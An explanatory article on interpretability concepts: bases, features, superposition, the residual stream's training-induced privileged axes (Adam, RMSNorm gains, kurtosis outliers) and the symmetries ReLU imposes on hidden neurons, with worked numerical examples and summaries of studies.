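# Bases and features in neural network representations

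## What a basis and a feature are, and how the disagreement arose

An artificial neural network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per category, but nobody assigns a meaning to the lists in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, so they need an account of what those numbers represent. They usually treat the numbers as combinations of *features*, which are variables such as the presence of a curve at some spot in an image, or whether a word is a noun.

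Researchers disagree about whether a layer has one correct coordinate system for such a description, and whether finding a network's features means finding that system. The dispute is partly about how networks work and partly due to the word "basis", which has a strict meaning in linear algebra and a much looser one in interpretability.

### Activation vectors and bases

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A layer of 512 numbers therefore represents each input as a point in 512-dimensional space. A *neuron* is one coordinate of a hidden layer, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space. Each neuron is also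 a direction, pointing along its own axis.

A *basis* of a d-dimensional space is a set of directions that span the space and are independent. Spanning means that every vector is a weighted sum of the directions, and independence means that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. Every basis has exactly d members and gives each vector exactly one set of weights, called the vector's coordinates. The coordinates are unique because the directions are independent. If two different sets of weights produced the same vector, subtracting one set from the other would give a weighted sum equal to zero, and we could then rearrange that sum to write one direction as a weighted sum of the others.

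Suppose a layer has two neurons and an input produces the activation vector (3, 4), whose entries are its coordinates along the neuron axes. We can rotate the axes to point along u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives the new coordinates, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along u and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0 along v. The same vector now has coordinates (5, 0). A second input with activation vector (−4, 3) gets the coordinates (0, 5). Each input has two nonzero coordinates along the neuron axes but only one along u and v.

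Rotating the axes changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself, and the next layer can be adjusted to give the same output. If R is the rotation matrix that turns old coordinates x into new coordinates Rx, and the next layer multiplies its input by W, then replacing W with WR⁻¹ gives exactly the old output, because WR⁻¹Rx = Wx. If the network used only matrix multiplication, there would be no mathematical reason to prefer one set of axes. ReLU provides a reason, because rotating a vector and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU and then rotating.

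In interpretability papers, "basis" often means any set of directions that researchers use to describe activation vectors, however many there are. Suppose one keeps the two neuron axes and adds u as a third direction. The vector (3, 4) is then 3 times the first axis plus 4 times the second. It is also 5 times u, or 1.5 times the first axis plus 2 times the second plus 2.5 times u, and infinitely many other combinations work too. The three directions span the plane but are not independent, so coordinates are no longer unique. Getting a single answer requires an extra rule, such as preferring the combination with the fewest nonzero weights. Papers often call such a set an "overcomplete basis", but *dictionary* is the better word because the directions in a basis must be independent.

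### Features as the fundamental unit

The idea that networks are made of features is older, but its best-known statement is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by six researchers then at OpenAI. It makes three claims: that features are the "fundamental unit" of neural networks and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into *circuits*, which researchers can study rigorously; and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The researchers called these claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong, and argued that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it might be wrong too.

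Their glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning one number for each input. This definition is broad enough to cover quantities that no person could describe, and the glossary keeps a separate term, *meaningful feature*, for one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as a floppy ear. Other authors call something a feature only if it is interpretable. The definition that matters for the question about bases lies between these two: a feature is a variable that the network represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

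Much of the evidence in the essay comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One early layer contains neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image to excite one of the neurons, curves appeared in the image. The photographs that excited the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also found that simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer excite each neuron through positive weights arranged in the shape of its curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. When they set weights by hand in this pattern, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Later neurons that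 respond to circles and spirals take the curve detectors as inputs.

This is good evidence that the network contains a curve variable and uses it. It is weaker evidence that such features are "fundamental". Each argument tests only one proposed feature, so hundreds of neurons could pass all seven tests and a researcher still wouldn't know whether the list of features was complete, or whether a different list would work as well.

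The essay also describes neurons that don't line up with features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the images that excite it show all three, with no subtle property in common. Such *polysemantic* neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in the same network that detects cars cleanly, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

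Later writers defined superposition more precisely. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* uses the term to mean that a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature can be spread over several neurons without this being true. In the example above, the directions u and v each mix two neurons, but they are only two directions in a two-dimensional space. A layer full of polysemantic neurons might therefore have a basis of features that is rotated away from the neuron axes, or it might have too many features to form a basis. These cases are hard to tell apart by looking at individual neurons, and they have different remedies. The remedy in the rotated case is to look for the rotation.

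In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters as the program and its architecture as the machine that runs it. Someone reading a compiled program has to work out where in memory each variable is stored. Finding a basis seems to be the corresponding step for a network.

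### The 2022 exchange

In 2022 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss unfinished work, proposed a way to calculate the right rotation. The work used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The method uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the next layer computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and −4x₁ + 3x₂ from the two neurons in the earlier example. Both outputs depend on both neurons, so all four entries of the Jacobian are nonzero. In the coordinates along u and v, the same outputs are 5 times the first coordinate and 5 times the second. Each output now depends on only one coordinate, so two of the four entries are zero.

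The author proposed searching for rotations that make the Jacobian as sparse as possible, with as many zeros as possible. The search starts from the pixels and takes their coordinate system as given, on the grounds that early features are local. For example, a line in the bottom right corner does not depend on pixels in the top left. The search then finds a rotation for each hidden layer in turn, beginning with the first. It could also start from the output and work backwards. To search by gradient descent, the author wrote each rotation as the matrix exponential of B − Bᵀ, which is a rotation for any values in B, and adjusted B. In the MNIST network, the search had little effect on the first and last layers but changed the middle layer drastically.

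The author called this the most obvious thing that nobody seemed to have tried, and did not claim to have discovered a fundamental basis. Commenters suggested two ways to test whether the basis was fundamental. The Jacobian of a nonlinear network differs from input to input, so one test was to look for a single rotation that makes it sparse for many inputs at once. The other was to take two consecutive stages of the network, find the best rotation of the layer between them, first as the output of the earlier stage and then as the input of the later one, and check whether the two rotations agree, as they should if the coordinates are meaningful in the network. The author planned to try the first test and doubted that the rotations in the second would match.

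Another commenter doubted the whole approach, arguing that if the superposition hypothesis is true and features are sparse enough, the network does not compute in any one basis, and no rotation can match neurons to features one to one. Rotating d axes still gives only d axes, so if there are more than d features, some of them will have no axis of their own.

Another commenter, who defended the idea, replied that the network would still think in some basis, but one that did not match human concepts. Suppose dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training data, and the network does well with one feature that responds to both. Then for that network, the defender argued, dog heads and car fronts are "the same thing". The sceptic disagreed, because a network can store two quantities in one number and still recover them separately, provided they do not occur together and the stored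 number need not rise steadily with each. The sceptic knew of no practical network in which anyone had found that exact encoding. The defender had not known that such an encoding was possible, and changed the claim to say that the network would have a concept for which people lack a short description.

The two then discovered that they had different goals. The sceptic had in mind a basis that people could interpret, and warned that it might need exponentially more elements than there are neurons. The defender was not especially interested in that, and wanted to find the "elementary unit of neural networks", whatever it turned out to be, and build theorems and eventually a predictive theory on it. The sceptic asked how strictly the defender was using the word "basis". To the sceptic, this sounded like the proposal in *Zoom In* to treat features as the elementary unit, and finding the features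 a network uses, and how it uses them, is not equivalent to finding the basis in which it thinks. The defender admitted to using the language imprecisely, and added that on some definitions a small vision network does not think at all.

The defender conceded the wording, but not the idea that networks have elementary units that someone might find. The follow-up remark concerns only the word "thinking". The sceptic had not ruled out such units either. In a parallel discussion, the post's author had guessed that networks which fit their training data perfectly would mostly avoid superposition. The sceptic answered with an example of two independent features that each appear in 5% of inputs. They appear together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of inputs, or one in 400 (the comment gives 0.00025, a slip that doesn't affect the argument), so giving each feature its own neuron would be wasteful. The author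 accepted the point. But the sceptic then said that the warning applied to the search for an interpretable basis in activation space, and that other sparse descriptions of a network's computation might well exist. One could imagine an expanded copy of the network with one neuron per feature, though it might be impractically large.

Later work on sparse Jacobians dropped the restriction to rotations. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries.

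### Four questions in one

The commenters were arguing about at least four things, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

Whether some axes are special depends on how people build and train the network. An axis is special if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from the axes of a rotated copy, and a coordinate system made of such axes is a *privileged basis*. Researchers using the rotation method assumed special axes at the pixels and looked for axes in between. A special axis need not carry a clean feature. For example, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 lies on an axis that ReLU makes special, but it responds to three unrelated things.

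The features can form a strict basis if they are independent and there are exactly d of them. The defender's dog-or-car example shows how one might keep a basis by merging features until only d remain. Merging dog heads and car fronts is harmless if the later layers always treat them alike, because the network then has one variable. But if some later neuron responds to dogs alone, the network uses two variables, and counting them as one hides part of its computation.

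The phrase "the basis the network itself uses" presupposes that the set of features is unique. But a layer with more features than dimensions needs a dictionary, and a dictionary allows the same vector to be written as many different combinations of its elements. Many dictionaries may also fit the same activations about equally well. Another comment under the 2022 post listed signs of a promising candidate: it arises naturally in the mathematics of networks, it makes them much easier for people to understand, it follows from a theory of what networks are really doing, or it captures their behaviour with fewer free parameters than the neurons do. These signs may not all favour the same candidate. One can also accept superposition but doubt that there are definite units to find. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates the claim that networks have feature "atoms" from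 the claim that they can hold more atoms than dimensions. It describes superposition as the less complicated of the two ideas, and criticises how vaguely people often state the claim that features are directions.

Different circuits may use different sets of directions. Several parts of a network can read the same activation vector, each through its own weights. One might respond to u and v while another responds to the neuron axes, and in two dimensions both pairs are bases for the same plane. Each circuit would then have its own natural set of directions, but no single set would be natural for the whole layer. The proposed comparison of rotations for consecutive stages tests for this kind of difference by checking whether each stage reads its input in the same coordinates the previous stage used to write it.

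## The residual stream: axes made special by training

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. Attention layers read this vector and move information between tokens, MLP layers read it and process each token separately, and both add their results back to it. A short calculation shows that this design gives the vector's axes no special role. In trained models, though, a few axes carry far larger values than the rest, and researchers have spent several years working out why.

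### A rotation that leaves the function unchanged

An MLP layer turns the vector x into x + W_out f(W_in x). The matrix W_in reads from the stream, f is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden neuron separately, and W_out writes the result back. Take any rotation R. Its transpose Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, so RᵀR leaves every vector as it was. Now replace x with Rx, W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and W_out with R W_out. The layer computes

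Rx + R W_out f(W_in Rᵀ Rx) = R(x + W_out f(W_in x)),

which is the old output rotated by R. The next layer therefore also receives a rotated vector, and the same replacement works there. It works for attention layers too, because they also read and write the stream through matrices. Finally, one rotates the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start, and puts Rᵀ into the matrix that turns the last vector into predictions. The model then computes exactly the same function with completely different coordinates in its residual stream. The hidden neurons keep their old values, and f still fixes their axes.

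Transformers also normalise the vector before each layer uses it. Many recent models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the square root of its average squared coordinate. This division doesn't single out any axes, because the divisor depends only on the vector's length and the number of coordinates, and a rotation changes neither. The divisor is √(25/2), or about 3.54, for both the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example and its rotated version (5, 0).

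Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5). The original vectors have the same length, but the second result is five times as long as the first, so the effect depends on the axes. The dependence is narrow, because subtracting the mean removes only the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), one direction out of perhaps thousands. Subtracting the mean is also a matrix multiplication, so neighbouring weight matrices can absorb it, leaving RMSNorm, as derived in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). Without this step, LayerNorm lacks the rotation symmetry of RMSNorm. In a numerical check in *KroQuant* (2026), a random rotation in 64 dimensions changed the output of RMSNorm by at most 0.0000017 and that of LayerNorm by up to 0.92.

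Both kinds of normalisation usually end by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. The next matrix can also absorb these gains. The method in *QuaRot* (2024) does this, then rotates language models to reduce unusually large coordinates, which makes the models easier to compress to four-bit numbers. If the gains stay separate, far fewer changes of coordinates preserve the model's function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that a model with RMSNorm and distinct gains then allows only reorderings and sign flips of its coordinates. For example, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function.

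The set of functions that a transformer can compute therefore gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but the form in which its weights are stored and trained does, because each gain scales a single coordinate.

### The kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers found that certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This was surprising because a large feature that points in a random direction should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, and counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with outliers.

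To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured *kurtosis*. They subtracted the mean from the coordinates of an activation vector, then divided the average fourth power of the results by the square of their average second power. Fourth powers give extreme values a lot of weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width.

A vector with no special axes should also score about 3. The coordinates of a randomly oriented feature look like draws from a bell curve, because drawing every coordinate from the same bell curve and rescaling the vector to length one produces a random direction. An activation vector is a sum of such features at different strengths, and a sum of independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve.

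A single outlier can raise the kurtosis sharply. Suppose 1,279 coordinates come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the last one is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, at roughly 0.56 each, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that the kurtosis in their model was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

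A score well above 3 is good evidence of special axes, but a score of 3 doesn't show that there are none. Each axis could carry its own feature, and the test would miss this if the feature values followed a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues thought such values unlikely because they expected many features to be inactive on most inputs. The test also doesn't show what a large coordinate represents, or whether it represents anything.

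### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that does not depend on the axes, because it subtracts no mean and uses a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested rounding as another possible cause of the special axes. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a model might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should make its predictions worse. Elhage and colleagues rotated every matrix in their model, and its prediction error changed by much less than the difference between training runs with different random starting weights.

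Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation to read from the stream and its reverse to write to it, so the layers shared one coordinate system and the stream had another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates.

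Both models performed essentially as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. But the shared-rotation model had outliers about as extreme as before when measured in the coordinates its layers used. The independent-rotations model had only slight traces of them, mainly in its early layers. The outliers seem to form along the axes in which the layers store their weights, and to become large only when many layers share those axes.

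The remaining suspected cause was Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. Elhage and colleagues did not train a model without Adam, and they said some unidentified mechanism might still be involved.

### Changing the optimizer

Two other researchers made the missing comparison and posted it on LessWrong. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same prediction error, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD, so the lack of outliers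 with SGD is not just a result of undertraining.

This is strong evidence that the optimizer matters, but Adam differs from SGD both in depending on the axes and in adapting its step sizes. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separated these two differences in *From Attention to Activation*. They found the same pattern in models based on GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam, 70 under RMSProp, which also scales the step for each weight, and about 3 under SGD. They then built an optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. When they combined it with a change to attention that had not removed the outliers by itself, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. A model can therefore be trained with adaptive steps and not develop outliers, if Adam works along different axes from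 the ones in which the model stores its weights.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this divides each entry of the gradient by its own size. If two weights have the gradient (3, 4), SGD moves them along the line through (3, 4), while Adam moves them along (3/3, 4/4) = (1, 1). In the rotated axes u and v from the earlier example, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam's step is (1, 0). In the original coordinates, that step is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 1), so Adam's step depends on the choice of axes.

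Squaring causes this. Rotating (3, 4) and then squaring each entry gives (25, 0), while squaring first gives (9, 16), which the same rotation turns into (18.2, 2.4). Reordering the entries or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem. Sweeney found these same changes of coordinates in models with separate gains.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, developed a general test for whether an optimizer respects rotations. Write the gradient as a matrix G, and let Q be a rotation that acts on each of its rows. An optimizer respects the rotation if replacing G with GQ always multiplies the step by Q. Singh showed that a rule which uses only the current gradient passes this test for every rotation exactly when its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. Steps of this form pass because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so the rotation leaves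 H unchanged and multiplies the step by Q.

SGD passes the test, and so does Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers use for large language models. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and factors the result into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the strength of each. It then uses UVᵀ as the step, which gives all the directions equal strength. Rotating the gradient by Q turns Vᵀ into VᵀQ, so the step becomes UVᵀQ, which is the original step rotated by Q.

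Singh also tested whether the dependence on axes changes what a model learns. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only the product W_QᵀW_K affects the comparison. Applying the same rotation to both matrices doesn't change the product. Singh made two copies of a small transformer that differed only by such rotations, and trained both on addition modulo 47 with the same data in the same order. The copies stayed equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding errors. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products were 56% apart. The copies trained with Muon also diverged, but no further than a control pair that started about one ten-millionth apart, so Singh attributed this to numerical instability.

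The experiment shows that the choice of axes can affect which solution Adam finds, not only the coordinates in which it appears. The two copies began as the same function but ended with different products, and no rotation of the heads could make those products equal. These axes lie inside an attention head, so the experiment is not direct evidence about the residual stream.

Adam may even benefit from some axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of weight space, although some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained as well as the original, so the useful axes are probably not those of the residual stream.

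### Muon alone does not remove the outliers

If Adam's step were the only cause, replacing Adam with Muon should solve the problem. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575.12 |
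| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus a single gain in RMSNorm and extra matrices next to the embeddings | 0.04 |

Developers who use Muon often still train the embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, with Adam because this is faster. A part of the model that writes directly into the stream is then still trained by an optimizer that depends on the axes. The extra matrices in the last row mix the coordinates of the embeddings before they reach the other layers, and the single gain replaces the separate ones. The resulting model had no outliers and scored an average of 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the model trained with Adam.

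This result can be reconciled with the earlier ones if Adam and the separate gains can each produce outliers, so that removing only one of them isn't enough. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues both found that using a single gain does not help, but they kept Adam for the rest of the model.

Results for another optimizer, SOAP, also suggest that the axes matter. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAP as Adam in rotated coordinates, with the rotation calculated from the gradient. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that switching to SOAP slowed the growth of kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model.

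### Whether the model uses the outliers

Elhage and colleagues concluded that the special axes were probably a side effect of training, because models without them worked just as well. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the outliers are useful because they control the scale of the other coordinates. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one number, and a very large coordinate increases that number, which makes all the others smaller. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 100 and the rest are around 1, the divisor is about 3, so the other coordinates shrink to about a third of their size.

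Part of their evidence is that, in models with outliers, the gains for those coordinates are much smaller than average, for example 0.006 where the mean is about 1. The large value therefore affects the normalisation and then almost disappears. They also trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on the values in the stream. A cap of 100 made training break down, and a cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final error. In a variant that already had gates in its attention layers, they added a small gate after RMSNorm, which gave the model another way to rescale its activations. The largest values fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the error fell slightly.

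Both views can be right. RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the length of the vector, so a large component in any direction would shrink the others equally well. The need to control the size of the other components explains why the vector has a large component, but not why that component lies along an axis, which Adam and the separate gains can explain.

### Reading meaning from the signs of coordinates

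We learn little about features from an outlier that only controls volume. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* (2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, comes close to making the stronger claim that ordinary coordinates carry meaning individually. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through a language model on its own and recorded only the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or countries, Nalagatla took 50 example tokens and found the coordinates whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token's score for a category is the share of those coordinates on which it has the expected sign.

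In four language models, this score ranked a random member of a category above a random token outside it 97 to 99% of the time. The best single coordinate did so 77 to 84% of the time on average. Random sets of 50 tokens did worse than every real category. In untrained copies of two of the models, no category had a single coordinate that reached 75%, and in an untrained copy of a third, only 11 categories did.

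Nalagatla also flipped the signs of a category's coordinates while the model was running. This lowered the model's scores for the category's words, by 5 to 24 points for most categories. Forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs had little effect. Flipping random coordinates also had little effect, as did flipping another category's coordinates once Nalagatla excluded those the two categories shared. The intervention needed at least 200 to 500 coordinates and worked only near the output.

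These controls show that training creates the patterns and that the model uses the information in them. They don't show that the axes are special, because Nalagatla reports no test on a randomly rotated copy of the trained activations. The method would probably work there too. If two vectors are at an angle θ (in radians), their components along a random direction have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π, which is two-thirds for vectors 60 degrees apart and half for vectors at right angles. With 2,560 coordinates, the share of matching signs therefore gives a good estimate of the angle between two vectors in almost any coordinate system. If animal words have similar activation vectors, the signs of their coordinates will tend to match whichever way the axes point.

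The same problem affects another of the study's arguments. Nalagatla trained a linear classifier for each category and found that its weights almost always had the same signs as the category's pattern. He took this to mean that the classifier had learned to use each axis separately. But a linear classifier has one weight per coordinate in any basis. If animal words tend to be positive on a coordinate, the classifier will usually give that coordinate a positive weight, even in a rotated copy. Comparing the best single coordinate in the original model with the best one after a random rotation would be more informative.

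The patterns are also very broad. In one model, each pattern that Nalagatla found without labels used about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates, so it is closer to a direction spread across the space than to a feature with its own axis. Nalagatla claims only that the original coordinates are good enough for reading features in practice, not that they are the unique or best basis, and the evidence supports that narrower claim.

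Some features may still lie along special axes. The paper comparing Adam with SGD mentions early evidence that directions learned by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates. But a direction does not have to lie along an axis to be a feature. Rotating a trained model spreads its outliers over all the coordinates, yet every feature remains, in a rotated direction, and the later layers use it exactly as before. Training can favour axes that the network's function does not depend on, so a search for features in the residual stream has to consider all directions.

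## Hidden neurons: axes made special by the architecture

Rotating the residual stream can leave a transformer's output unchanged, but rotating an MLP's hidden neurons generally cannot. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs z = (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, z becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order matters because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the directions of the axes.

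### Changes of coordinates that ReLU allows

The next layer might still be able to correct the difference by multiplying by a suitable matrix. For a change of coordinates A, this requires a matrix B such that ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z. Trying a few values of z is enough to find all the matrices A for which this works.

If z = (−1, 0), then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) must be zero too, and the first column of A has no negative entries. The same argument applies to the other columns. If z = (1, 0), then Az is the first column of A, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and B ReLU(z) is the first column of B, so these columns are equal. If z = (1, −1), then ReLU(Az) is ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the first two columns of A, and B ReLU(z) is a. These are equal only if, in every row, a or b is zero. The same holds for every pair of columns, so each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. If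 A is also invertible, it can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved this for layers of any width and worked out the equivalent for other nonlinear functions. The S-shaped sigmoid, for example, allows only reordering. Rescaling works for ReLU because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) when c is positive. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes, so the units along a neuron's axis are arbitrary even though the axis's direction is fixed.

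Some networks also allow other changes. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect and can be changed freely, as long as they stay that way (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*). Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights allow only reordering and rescaling. Their experiments suggest that such settings become rarer as networks get deeper and more common as the layers and the input get wider together. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that one can also copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes rely on particular weights or on extra neurons, so they don't make rotations possible in general.

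Retraining the later layers doesn't repair a rotated layer either. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) inserted a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity in an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. The retrained networks made far more errors than the original, about as many as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. In a similar test, Godfrey and colleagues found that random reordering and rescaling did much less damage than a rotation.

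### Special axes and feature directions

These results show that the neuron axes matter to the computation, but not that features lie along them. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number x by feeding x to one neuron and −x to another. The next layer then adds the two outputs to get |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The axes are essential here because rotating the inputs (x, −x) by 45 degrees turns them into (1.41x, 0), and ReLU then erases every negative x. But if the later layers use only |x|, they read it along the diagonal (1, 1), which is not the axis of either neuron.

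There is still a reason to expect features to line up with neurons. If a feature has a neuron to itself, the network can apply a threshold to it without other features shifting the result. Whether training produces this arrangement is an empirical question.

### Single neurons and random directions

An early answer was that it does not. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the test images that most activated a single neuron with those whose activation vectors reached furthest along a random direction in the same layer. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the images in each set seemed to share a theme, such as digits with a similar stroke. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

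Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how well each theme fitted. Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so the few images at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. They also noted that this kind of inspection doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual judgement with a score. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit (a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image), they marked the regions with the strongest 0.5% of its activations. They divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept's labelled pixels by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if this ratio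 exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They applied the test to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which has 256 units. A random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and larger partial rotations reduced it more than smaller ones. The rotation destroyed no information, since a network could reverse it before the next layer. The concepts must therefore have been closer to the neuron axes than to random ones. A later version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported a significant drop in both networks tested.

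Godfrey and colleagues connected this alignment to the nonlinearity. In an ordinary ResNet-50, another image classifier, rotating a layer's output reduced the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. Rotation made no difference in a version they trained without the ReLU at that point. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinearity there, rotation increased the number. The two networks without the nonlinearity had far fewer interpretable units with or without rotation, so removing the ReLU did more than turn the features away from the axes.

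However, neurons can align with features much more closely than random directions do, even if no feature is confined to a single neuron. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over four of 256 neurons. The cosine between its direction and each of those four neurons' axes is 0.5 (it would be 1 if they were identical). The best of 256 random directions would typically reach only about 0.2.

Evidence from language models fits this intermediate picture. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By "feature" they meant a property of the text that most people would recognise. One of their tests measured how well a single number could distinguish a compound word such as "social security" from phrases that contain only one of its words. They trained a classifier on each of the most promising neurons in a layer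 and kept the 50 best. They did the same with the coordinates of five random bases, so that they compared the best neurons with the best random directions. The neurons predicted the phrases better. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also did well.

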